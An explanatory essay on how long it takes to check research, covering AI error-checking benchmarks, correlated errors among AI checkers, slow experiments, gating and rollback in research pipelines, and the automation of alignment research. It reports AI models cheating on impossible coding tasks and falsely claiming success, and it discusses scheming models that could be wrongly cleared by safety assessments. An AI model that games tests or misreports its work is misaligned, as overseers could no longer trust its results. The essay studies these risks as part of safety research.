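The rise from 21% to 90% exaggerates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues used a more flexible grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. They also kept the kind of error that o3 was already best at. Given four tries, o3 had found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors, but none of its duplicated images.

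*K2-Horizon* introduced a larger test of mathematical reading, with 717 errors in 200 preprints, drawn mostly from corrections the authors later made. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, including 45 of the 47 most serious, but it found every listed error in only 46% of the preprints. It reported about 15 problems per preprint, compared with two to seven for the other ten models. The scoring did not penalise false alarms.

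In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. No system caught seven of the errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no review mentioned that some might be missing. Unlike a contradiction, an omission isn't visible in the text, so a reader has to know what a complete paper would contain to spot it.

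#### The cost of false alarms

AI can review papers quickly and cheaply. Kong and colleagues report that automated systems can write a paper for as little as $15, and GPT-5.5 reviewed Litvak's ten papers for about 30 cents each. But it made 512 comments on them, and nobody has measured how many were right. If a person needed five minutes to judge each comment, checking the comments on one paper would take more than four hours on average. FARS wrote a paper every 2.3 hours, so it would outpace that person even if they worked around the clock.

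Some researchers used Google's tool to get feedback on their papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences, STOC (theory) and ICML (machine learning). In surveys, 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The tool was still useful, since 12% of the STOC respondents and 35% of the ICML respondents said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

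Economists have begun to run such checks on a large scale. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* on two of them. An AI verifier examined 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents and found at least one severe error in 842. Separately, AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers that leading journals had accepted in 2026 and found a grave error in one in ten. The methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

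The same report describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda, who found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in economic theory but can't yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find the flaw. This fits the earlier hypothesis that discovering an error is harder than confirming one.

### When repeated checks miss the same errors

Suppose each check finds an error with probability r, independently of the other checks. Finding the error then takes 1/r checks on average, which is almost five at o3's recall on SPOT and about 1.3 at Astra's recall on the mathematics preprints. If the checks run one after another and each takes a day, the average latency is 1/r days.

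But 1/r is too low if repeated checks miss the same errors. Suppose a checker always catches the same half of all errors. Its recall is 50%, so the formula predicts that catching an error takes two checks on average. But the first check finds every error this checker can catch, and repeating it will never find the rest.

A less extreme case is also worse than the formula suggests. If half of the errors are easy and each check has a 90% chance of catching them, while the other half are hard and each check has a 10% chance, the recall of a single check is again 50%. Easy errors take an average of 1.1 checks to catch and hard ones take ten, for an overall average of 5.6.

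Real checkers tend to miss the same errors. On SPOT, o3 found an average of 18.4% of the errors per run and 37.8% across four runs combined. If the misses in each run had been independent, four runs would have found about 56%. Litvak ran each of the general-purpose models three more times, and the extra runs found no new errors.

Checking with different models helps more than running the same model repeatedly. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared the errors found by Claude Opus 4.7, by GPT-5.5 and by a group of cheaper models. Of the errors that at least one of the three found, only 32% were found by all three.

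Even a large and varied group of models misses some errors. In the *K2-Horizon* test, all 11 models missed the same 72 of the 717 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have had only about 0.6 missed errors in common. Part of the difference must come from errors that are hard for any reader, human or AI, and part may come from the models' shared blind spots. Repeating the same checks will not catch either kind of error.

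#### Checkers that resemble the author

The situation is worse if, as in Jeannot's scenario, the same model produces a result and checks it. Suppose the model has learned from its training data that a certain statistical test works on small samples, when it doesn't. It uses the test in an analysis, and a second copy, which has learned the same thing, approves the analysis. The second copy might catch 80% of errors in general and still miss this one every time.

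*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how convincing each model's errors were in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same bias towards models from the checker's own family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models that resembled them more closely.

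In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of two other models. This could be a bias toward its own work, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer did so more often, which supports using a checker from a different one. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging other models' answers, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The benefit may depend on the task.

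Better models won't necessarily solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Stronger checkers will miss fewer errors, but a second checker will catch a smaller share of the errors the first one misses.

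### An audit that nobody could check

In October 2026 an anonymous author published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of 138 papers by two economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately examined every paper and recalculated its main numbers from the economists' own files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent tried to refute each reported problem and discarded those it refuted. The audit listed 2,035 problems and rated 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number.

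Cowen (2026) publicised the audit on 28 October in a blog post of the same title. Zucman responded the next day. According to Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, Zucman called the audit's promotion a hit job and said that other researchers had scrutinised the work for years and that its code and data were public. The auditor had published a list of problems for each paper, but not the code or data behind the audit. Kelkar reports that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is hopeful about AI replication in general but thinks this omission "is enough to ignore the exercise".

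Outsiders therefore can't measure the audit's false-alarm rate by rerunning it. The evidence on shared errors suggests that the two auditors and the adjudicator are worth fewer than three independent opinions. The audit also reported that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction made the economists' claims look stronger than they were. This could be because the papers were biased or because the auditors were instructed to look for weaknesses, and readers can't tell which without seeing the instructions.

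Some of the listed problems are disputes over assumptions, which recalculation can't settle because both sides' arithmetic can be correct. One paper lost marks because it counted all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Such choices can change results substantially. In August 2026, before the audit, Piketty, Saez and Zucman argued in *Income Inequality in the United States* that eight differences in method explained three-quarters of the gap between their estimates of the top 1%'s income share and those of two other economists.

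The audit may have shortened the search for errors, but it left a backlog of 2,035 alleged problems. At half an hour each, they would take one person about six months of full-time work to assess. Kelkar expects cheap AI reviews to be useful when authors and reviewers cooperate, but to produce an endless exchange of papers and rebuttals when they are opponents.

### Experiments that take time

Faster computers can speed up reruns and proof checking, but they can't make a battery age faster. Suppose somebody tries to replicate the battery result with new batteries. The old battery lasted 1,000 charging cycles, the new one supposedly lasts 2,000, and each cycle takes four hours. Confirming the claim would take 8,000 hours, or about eleven months. If the new battery lasts only 1,100 cycles, it will fail after about six months, so a false claim can take less time to detect.

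Testing a hundred batteries at once would give a more precise answer, but not an earlier one. Engineers can speed up the wear by heating the batteries or charging them faster, but they then have to assume that batteries wear out in the same way under those harsher conditions. Biologists similarly have to wait for cells to divide, crops to grow and animals to age.

Clinical trials have some of the longest minimum checking times. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 trials are the large, late-stage tests that usually come before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

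Suppose a clinical trial needs 600 patients, and 100 hospitals each enrol one patient every two months. Recruitment takes a year. If doctors then follow each patient for a year, the last patient finishes two years after recruitment began, and the analysis and the regulator's review come after that. Doubling the number of hospitals would cut recruitment to six months, but adding more hospitals would not shorten the follow-up.

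The trial could instead enrol 2,400 patients and follow each for three months, which would give the same 600 patient-years of observation. This might be enough if the drug's benefits and risks stayed the same throughout treatment. But scarring can progress slowly and some side effects appear late, so a three-month trial can't show what happens in the ninth month. Doctors can sometimes shorten the wait by using an early sign, such as a change in lung function, as a stand-in for survival. The result then depends on how well that sign predicts survival.

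Running trials side by side prevents a queue, but each trial still takes just as long, and all of them draw on the same limited pool of patients. If an AI system designed a hundred promising drugs for the same disease in a week, testing each in a 600-person trial would require 60,000 willing patients.

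## What does slow checking mean for automated alignment research?

A drug trial can take years, but regulators can wait for the result before most patients take the drug. It is harder to wait for proof that a new AI model is safe, because the most informative test may be what the model does after release. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that developers could therefore release a dangerous model even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

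### How a safety assessment could go wrong without sabotage

The plan they examine has each generation of AI agents help to assess the next. It starts with Agent 0, which researchers have confirmed is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 and a team of people study Agent 1 and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the research at each step. Part of this is already happening. Anthropic said in April 2026 that frontier models were contributing to the development of their successors.

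Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers could fail to align the next agent and believe they had succeeded. They set aside the danger that an agent sabotages the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because researchers would at least know that they had failed.

1. The developer needs an assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated. If assessments of this kind put the risk at 1%, about one model in a hundred should turn out to be scheming.
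2. Nobody can measure the alignment of an advanced model directly, because that would mean letting it act where it could do serious harm. Researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the model itself.
3. The assessment combines many results whose errors are correlated, so someone also has to judge how far the results share assumptions and methods.
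4. Both judgements are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone is not the problem. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy too, but people do it reliably.
5. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will make systematic errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
6. Most sciences correct such errors by trying things and seeing what fails. In alignment, the failure could be a catastrophe.

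Agents would therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and training them on human approval would not be enough.

The third step is easiest to see with numbers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an illustration, suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. A model that isn't scheming always passes each paper's test, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes all ten. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. An assessment that treated the tests as independent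 would be too low by a factor of more than ninety, even if no single paper contained a mistake. Checking each paper faster wouldn't help unless somebody also checked the theory.

### Why errors may be harder to spot in automated work

Human alignment research has the same weaknesses, so the worry about automation depends on whether AI makes them worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this:

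- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those that they don't.
- Agents may make alien mistakes. One might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model under test. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
- Agents that share weights and training data will produce more correlated errors than separate people would.
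- Agents produce far more research. An assessment may draw on so many results that nobody sees how they are connected, and reviewers in a hurry catch less.
- The alignment of systems much more capable than people may require arguments that no human can follow.

Only the volume of research is directly a matter of speed. The other four would lower the *recall* of checks even if agents worked at a human pace.

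The evidence for the five is uneven. AI checkers tend to share errors, as the previous section described, but arguments that humans can't understand are still only predicted. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests by the AI developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers caught these cases, so the cases show that agents produce misleading work, but not that it escapes notice.

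People could avoid overconfidence by trusting AI-written research much less, but they would also learn little from it. The programme would then be slow, which is a problem if other developers are not waiting.

### When the real test comes after deployment

Suppose an assessment wrongly clears Agent 1, the developer releases a new generation every six months, and Agent 1's misbehaviour is discovered only after eighteen months. By then Agent 1 has helped to assess Agent 2, Agent 2 has helped to assess Agent 3, and the assessment of Agent 4 is ready. These three assessments are *descendants* of the faulty one, as is any other research by these agents that is valid only if Agent 1 was trustworthy.

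In the earlier mathematical models, a flaw does more harm as more work builds on it. Here the first decision based on it may be enough to cause the harm, because that decision is whether to release Agent 1. *Rollback* is also much less effective than it is for papers, because a developer can withdraw a model but can't undo what it has already done.

Much depends on whether misbehaviour shows up early and in small ways. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it often does in current models, which tend to write out their intentions or deceive people clumsily. Their co-author Geoffrey Irving expects this to change. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed on the podcast of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he argued that companies' evidence comes from models that are still below human level in many ways, and that behaviour could shift suddenly once models pass that level.

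Irving's example was Sparrow, a model that DeepMind built around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after its developers also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. This shows how good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new kind of task. It is weak evidence about future models, though, because Sparrow was far less capable than today's models and Irving allows that better models may generalise better.

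### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that researchers have a real chance of doing this safely if they automate the work in the right order. He starts from how people evaluate research. They have a poor record of reaching agreement in conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can only think and argue. Their record is much better in biology or physics, where they can run experiments and check the mathematics.

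Much alignment research is experimental. In some ways it is easier than biology, because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, then use the extra labour to work out how to evaluate conceptual research.

In one of his proposed experiments, developers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know the field would try to reach those results with the model's help, perhaps by breaking the problem into smaller questions or by having AI systems debate it. Since specialists already know the answers, the experiment would show whether these methods let people judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether they catch the mistakes with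 AI help.

Carlsmith's target is also modest. He wants an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of the best human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than research far beyond them. If people can't recognise good work at that level, they could hardly have solved the problem by themselves. But he adds that people usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do honest work, and they may lack that reason with an AI.

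Carlsmith concedes that the safety case for even this first automated researcher would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He also concedes that a mistake in alignment might not allow a second try, whereas a mistake in ordinary AI development might lead to a failed training run.

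### Where the two sides disagree

Carlsmith thinks people could mostly combine the evidence themselves. Bowkis and colleagues think this is one of the steps where errors are most likely to go unnoticed, and they expect it to get harder as agents supply more of the evidence.

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. also disagree about how much people can learn from tasks with known answers. Carlsmith would train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can score. Bowkis et al. see this prediction as the weak point, because nobody can measure how well a skill carries over to a task without some way to judge work on that task.

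A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more pessimistic than either. The reader argues that work on making AI more capable is eventually tested against an objective measure, such as revenue, whereas people can assess alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Alignment research might therefore be inherently harder to automate, however much effort goes into it.

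So far, the evidence supports Carlsmith's first stage better than his second. On alignment problems with good benchmarks, AI agents have scored higher than experienced researchers' one-shot ideas, although Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The second stage requires agents that can devise and improve ways of evaluating research, and METR's failure to get useful evaluations from models suggests models aren't ready for this.

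There is also some evidence against debate, one of the methods Carlsmith would test. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. One way to win was to give a long, complicated, false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could only protest that something must be wrong, and Irving knows of no good solution.

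The most useful evidence would be a direct test of whether alignment researchers notice errors in AI-written work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give them faulty outputs without warning and count the flaws they catch, but its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. This is close to Carlsmith's string theory experiment, so the two sides largely agree on what to test next.

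### How much checking is left for people

In *Automation collapse* (2024), Irving and co-authors consider how much human work remains when people use experiments to check safety methods. In the least automated approach they describe, people design a safety method and AI fills in the details. In a more automated one, AI designs the method and people judge it by how the resulting models perform in tests. People could also check the AI's reasoning.

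Their main claim is that judging AI-designed methods by test results saves less human work than it seems to. To trust the results, people need a good argument that an unsafe model would have failed the tests. That argument deserves as much scrutiny as the argument for a method people designed themselves. People can avoid this by checking the AI's reasoning instead, but they then have to follow unfamiliar arguments about unfamiliar experiments.

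Whether people justify the tests or check the reasoning behind each method also affects verification latency. They can write the argument for a set of tests once, before the agents start, and it covers every method that goes through those tests. Checking the reasoning behind each method takes more time with every new method, so a backlog can build up. However, a flaw in the single argument for the tests undermines every method that passes them.

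Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, plans to use both theory and experiment to screen out false progress. If each let through one bad idea in five, and their errors were independent, only one bad idea in 25 would pass both. Resolution expects its proofs to cover only simplified cases, and is not confident that automation will work in time.

### Starting from what people have already found

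Automated researchers begin with the human literature, including results that nobody has checked. Chen and colleagues think their agents settled on such similar methods because they started from the literature. The agents' usual method against sycophancy was to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. On sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score in one run with a literature survey and 20.7% in one run without it. Two runs are too few to show how much the survey helps.

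If agents inherit a training method that doesn't work, they will probably find out, because every new version gets its own score. On jailbreaks, for example, Chen and colleagues' agents switched methods when another scored better. An inherited benchmark is more dangerous because, if it measures the wrong thing, the agents will try to improve the wrong thing and their rising scores will look like success. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about metrics that agents may one day invent, but it also applies to metrics that humans design.

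In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one agent scored 0.93 with a method built on an earlier human technique, which looks inside a model for a signal of whether statements are true. The score measured how useful that technique was. But the agents' work could not test whether the score, which also came from earlier human work, was a good stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves.

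An inherited method can also work but have a side effect that nobody knows about yet. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both used consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with or without pressure. In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues reported that this helps against sycophancy and jailbreaks. In June 2026, Africa and Mani reported that it can also entrench a model's existing misaligned tendencies. Chen and colleagues cite this risk to explain why their later trial on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled all ten failures together. Their main runs each targeted one failure, so an agent working on deception would not have seen a change in, say, power seeking.

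Chen and colleagues checked each benchmark they inherited by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses, looking for wrong labels and misunderstood questions. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a reader who could recognise a wrong label would have a 72% chance of finding at least one in 25 examples. But a benchmark with perfect labels can still be a poor predictor of how a model behaves after release.

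Another precaution is to start some agents in different research directions. When Wen and colleagues let all their agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few. Assigning each agent a different direction prevented this. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel. Benchmark scores were as good or better, but results in a separate behavioural audit were much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

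### Check the old results now, or wait?

Researchers could check the most relied-on human results before automation grows, or they could wait until AI can check them more cheaply.

Checking now depends on people being able to tell which results agents will rely on most, a problem discussed in the next section. It also depends on qualified checkers having the time and seeing flaws that earlier readers missed. Waiting depends on good AI checkers arriving soon and not having learned the same mistakes from the literature. Someone must also be able to find and repair whatever agents build in the meantime.

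As an illustration, suppose a field relies on 100 human results, ten of which are flawed. A check takes 40 hours and catches 80% of flaws, whether a person or an AI does it. People can do the checks now for $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. AI will be able to do them a year from now for $22 an hour, the cost of Wen and colleagues' agents, including computing. During that year, one new piece of work a week builds directly on each result, and any work that depends on a flawed result is wasted.

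| | People check now | AI checks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $600,000 | $88,000 |
| Flawed results in use during the year | 2 | 10 |
| Wasted dependents | 104 | 520 |
| Total cost if each dependent costs $35 | $604,000 | $106,000 |
| Total cost if each dependent costs $18,000 | $2.5 million | $9.4 million |

One small experiment took Chen and colleagues' agents about 1.6 agent-hours, which costs $35 at $22 an hour. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on their whole five-day project. The two policies cost the same when each piece of work that depends on the old results costs about $1,200. Waiting is therefore much cheaper if agents use those results only in small experiments, and much more expensive if they build whole projects on them.

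Shared mistakes make waiting less attractive. If the AI checkers catch only 40% of the flaws because they learned the other mistakes from the same papers, the break-even cost falls to about $820 per dependent when the waste is counted over two years.

These figures don't include the case that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which a safety assessment depends on an old result. A flaw in that result could do far more harm than wasting a project, so people should check the result before they rely on the assessment.

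The field can also divide the checking between AI agents and people. Agents can already rerun most experiments when the code and data are available, so there is little reason to delay those checks or spend many human hours on them. People would do better to spend their time checking benchmarks and other measures, because they can't detect a flaw in a measure from an agent's rising score on it.

Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model as the tasks become too easy, so people may have to repeat even a careful check of a benchmark with every new generation of models.

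## How can a research pipeline keep checks ahead of dependence?

Even a routine check of a benchmark takes time, and somebody has to decide what others may do with the benchmark in the meantime. The same decision comes up throughout a research pipeline, the steps from a question to a finished result. People can wait for each check, or carry on and be ready to undo their work. They can also check only the most important results, limit how far others may build on unchecked work, or produce less.

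### Waiting for the check

A *gate* is a rule that nothing may build on a result until it has passed a check. In the battery story, two groups spent twenty days building on a wrong measurement before somebody found the error on day 30. If they redid their work, they would finish on day 50. With a gate, they would have started on day 30 and also finished on day 50, with half the work. If the measurement had been right, the gate would have delayed them by thirty days without any benefit.

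Databases use gates constantly. A *transaction* is a group of changes that must all take effect or none, such as moving $100 from one bank account to another. It *commits* when the changes are complete. If something goes wrong first, it *aborts*, and the database restores the old values. Suppose a transaction has taken the $100 out of one account but not yet added it to the other. A second transaction that totals the bank's deposits at that moment will get a total $100 too low. Programmers call this a dirty read, and a standard rule called "read committed" prevents it by hiding each transaction's changes from others until it commits.

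If an older, checked result exists, a research gate can let people use it while a new one is being checked. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, similarly supplies the last committed version of the data while a change is in progress. The battery designers could have used the ordinary battery's lifetime until somebody had checked the additive.

A committed value can still be wrong. If a clerk types the wrong amount and the transaction commits, every later transaction will use that amount until someone corrects it. Research gates fail in the same way. When a flaw gets past the check, people may examine the approved result less closely than they would have without the gate.

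Celik and Al-Hashimi would require checks only before important decisions, with a named reviewer for each critical claim. A decision could go ahead without a check if the person accountable for the project explicitly accepted the risk. This exception keeps work moving, but under deadline pressure it could easily become routine.

Mo suggests also triggering a human review when an agent's confidence falls below a set level, when the agent has used a certain amount of computing, or when its output looks unusual. A confident agent that makes an ordinary-looking mistake early on would trigger none of these reviews, so reviews at fixed stages would still be necessary.

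Gates delay research least where checks are fast, as with the automated code review and scoring in the August 2026 study of alignment agents. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes another system with automated gates, in which AI reviewers score a hypothesis or an analysis on several criteria and a manager program compares the scores with set thresholds. In one run of almost 14 hours, the hypothesis gate failed twice and the manager sent the project back to the literature review. If a project uses up its allowed attempts, the manager marks it as blocked, even if every task is nominally complete. Without this limit, an agent could keep resubmitting until a reviewer happened to approve.

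Ferreira da Silva and colleagues in effect propose a gate for whole laboratories. Their two-year roadmap would lay the groundwork for verification in the first year and link laboratories across institutions in the second.

### Building first and withdrawing later

A database that lets transactions read uncommitted data has to handle cascading aborts. Suppose one transaction changes a price, another uses the new price to write an invoice, and a third uses the invoice to calculate tax. If the first aborts, the invoice and the tax are wrong, so the other two must abort as well.

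Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman set out the rules for such cases in their 1987 textbook *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*. At a minimum, a transaction that has read uncommitted data must not commit until the transaction it read from has committed. The invoice program may calculate early, but it can't finalize the invoice until then. In research, the second group could design its battery pack straight away but would not publish the design or order parts until the measurement passed its check.

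The restriction matters because some actions can't be undone. A database can restore an account balance, but it can't recover cash from a customer who has left the machine, so the bank should hold the cash until the transaction commits. Giving a drug to a patient and releasing an AI model are irreversible in the same way.

*Rollback* also requires a record of what depends on what. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, keep such a record inside an AI program. The program stores each belief together with its justifications, the other beliefs that support it. When it withdraws a belief, it follows the links and withdraws everything that no longer has a valid justification. For the battery, this works as follows:

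1. The program believes that the additive doubles the battery's life (A), that a small pack will last ten years (B), and that an electric bus is cheaper than a diesel one (C). B rests on A, and C rests on B.
2. Someone exposes A, and the program withdraws it.
3. B has no other justification, so the program withdraws B too.
4. C also has a justification from the fuel savings of buses already on the road. The program keeps C and drops only the justification that went through B.

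If two beliefs support only each other, the program withdraws both, which deals with the rings of claims that Celik and Al-Hashimi warn about. The program also keeps the justifications of withdrawn beliefs, so if A turns out to be right, it can restore B without anyone repeating the reasoning.

In October 2026 OpenAI rolled back a small piece of its research. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted the 722 manuscripts, on 372 mathematical problems, on 6 October. The next day it withdrew one because a sign error invalidated its argument, and two more because they used the faulty construction. OpenAI could do this quickly because it had produced all three papers and kept them in one place. If three universities had written them, someone would have had to find the two dependent papers and persuade their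 authors to withdraw them.

Most research has no record like the one in a truth maintenance system. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that papers compress many steps of reasoning into a narrative, so checking their validity takes a lot of work. This compression also makes it hard to trace which claims depend on which. Celik and Al-Hashimi want researchers to keep a map of their questions, claims, assumptions, sources, tests and outcomes, with links showing these dependencies. If a test contradicts a claim, everything that depends on the claim goes back for review. AI agents could draft and update the map, but people would have to correct it.

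The map of dependencies has to be nearly complete. If it contains 90% of the true links, following them from a flawed result to work four links away succeeds only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), unless there is another route. Maintaining the map also takes time. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not yet tested it, and they want studies to measure how much time it takes.

### Ten steps, with and without a gate

Suppose a project has ten steps, each dependent on the one before. A step takes one day to build and three days to check. One attempt in ten contains a flaw, and the check always finds it. Checks on different steps can run at the same time.

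With a gate, each attempt takes four days, because the next step can't start until the check is complete. A step needs 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the project takes

10 × 4 / 0.9 ≈ 44 days.

Without a gate, the team starts each step as soon as it has built the previous one. If there are no flaws, building takes ten days and the last check takes three more, for a total of 13. But there will be about 1.1 flaws on average (10 × 0.1/0.9). Each one costs four days: the day spent on the flawed step and the three days of later work that the team discards when the check comes back. The expected total is therefore

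13 + 1.11 × 4 ≈ 17 days.

| | With a gate | Without a gate, with full rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Days if no step is flawed | 40 | 13 |
| Delay per flaw (days) | 4 | 4 |
| Expected total (days) | 44.4 | 17.4 |
| Expected number of steps built, including repeats | 11.1 | 13.8 |

Each flaw delays the project by four days with or without a gate. The 27-day difference comes entirely from the nine three-day waits between steps. The team without a gate builds more because it discards about 2.7 sound-looking later steps on average. (A flaw near the end has fewer than three steps after it, and the team spends some of the delay waiting.)

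A gate wastes less of the builder's time if the builder has other work to do. Someone with four independent projects could spend one day in four on each while the checks on the others ran. Each project would still take about 44 days, but the builder would hardly ever be idle and would build fewer steps in total. AI agents can often work this way because they can switch to another project as soon as they finish a step. A gate wastes the most time when one urgent chain of work has to be finished before anything else can start.

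#### If checks miss some flaws

Suppose each check finds only 80% of flaws. Then 92% of attempts pass, including 90% that are sound and 2% that have flaws the check missed. About 2.2% of the accepted steps are therefore flawed, and there is a 20% chance that at least one of the ten steps is flawed.

This chance is the same with and without a gate. Both schedules also shorten slightly, to 43.5 and 16.5 days, because the team stops to repair fewer flaws. If the checks find only half the flaws, the schedules fall to 42 and 15 days but the chance of a hidden flaw rises to 42%, so a manager who looked only at the schedule would wrongly think the pipeline had improved.

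A gate with imperfect checks still needs dependency records. If somebody discovers a missed flaw after the project ends, the team has to trace and withdraw the later steps, just as a team without a gate would.

#### If rollback misses some dependents

Now suppose the checks are perfect again, but each time the team withdraws a flawed step, it overlooks one in five of the results built on that step, perhaps because someone copied an interim figure into another file. Checking a later step's own reasoning won't reveal the problem, since the reasoning may be sound and only its starting point false.

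When three results rest on a flaw, the chance of overlooking at least one is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Over the whole project, an average of 0.53 invalid results stay in use. A gate would reduce that to zero, because nobody would build on a step before it was checked. The gate adds 27 days of delay, which is worthwhile if an invalid result left in use does more harm than about 50 days of delay. That could easily be true of a wrong figure in a dosing guideline, but probably not of one in an internal draft.

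### Limiting the number of unchecked layers

A team can also choose something between these extremes by limiting how many unchecked results a new step may rest on, counting back along the chain. With a limit of one, the team can build step 2 while step 1 is waiting for its check, but can't start step 3 until step 1 has passed. In the ten-step project:

| Unchecked results a new step may rest on | Days if no step is flawed | Most later steps discarded per flaw |
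|---|---|---|
| 0 (a gate) | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 13 | 3 |

Allowing one layer saves 19 days, a second saves another five, and a third another three. Further layers make no difference here, because the check on a step is always complete by the time the team has built three more. Since most of the benefit comes from the first layer, a limit of one is a good compromise if rollback is unreliable.

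The procedure is simple to automate. Each unchecked result gets a dependency depth, which is one more than the highest depth among the unchecked results it uses, or one if it uses only checked results. The system blocks any new work that would exceed the maximum depth. Celik and Al-Hashimi already suggest recording the dependency depth of unchecked claims, along with their number, age and consequences, as a sign of how much checking is outstanding.

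A depth limit should also help when the original error is too far above the new work for checks to reach, as happened with two-level checks in the cumulative knowledge process. If unchecked chains are short, a checker can follow one all the way back. But if a checker misses a flaw, the flawed work still counts as checked, so a chain that rests on it can keep getting longer.

A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many results build directly on one unchecked result. A hundred agents could all do so without exceeding a limit of one. Popular benchmarks and top leaderboard entries produce this pattern, so they need a separate limit on direct dependents. Researchers could also evade a depth limit by combining several steps into one large result, or by recording a superficial check that resets the count.

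### Checking the most relied-on results first

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, argue that researchers should not try to replicate everything. They simulated a scientific community that either replicated every finding before publishing it, or published first and replicated only the findings that attracted the community's interest. Publishing first produced knowledge more efficiently under a variety of assumptions, even though more of the published findings were false.

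Their argument works because attention is uneven. If one finding in ten attracts interest, checking only those takes a tenth as many replications as checking every finding. The false findings among the other ninety per cent do little harm as long as nobody uses them.

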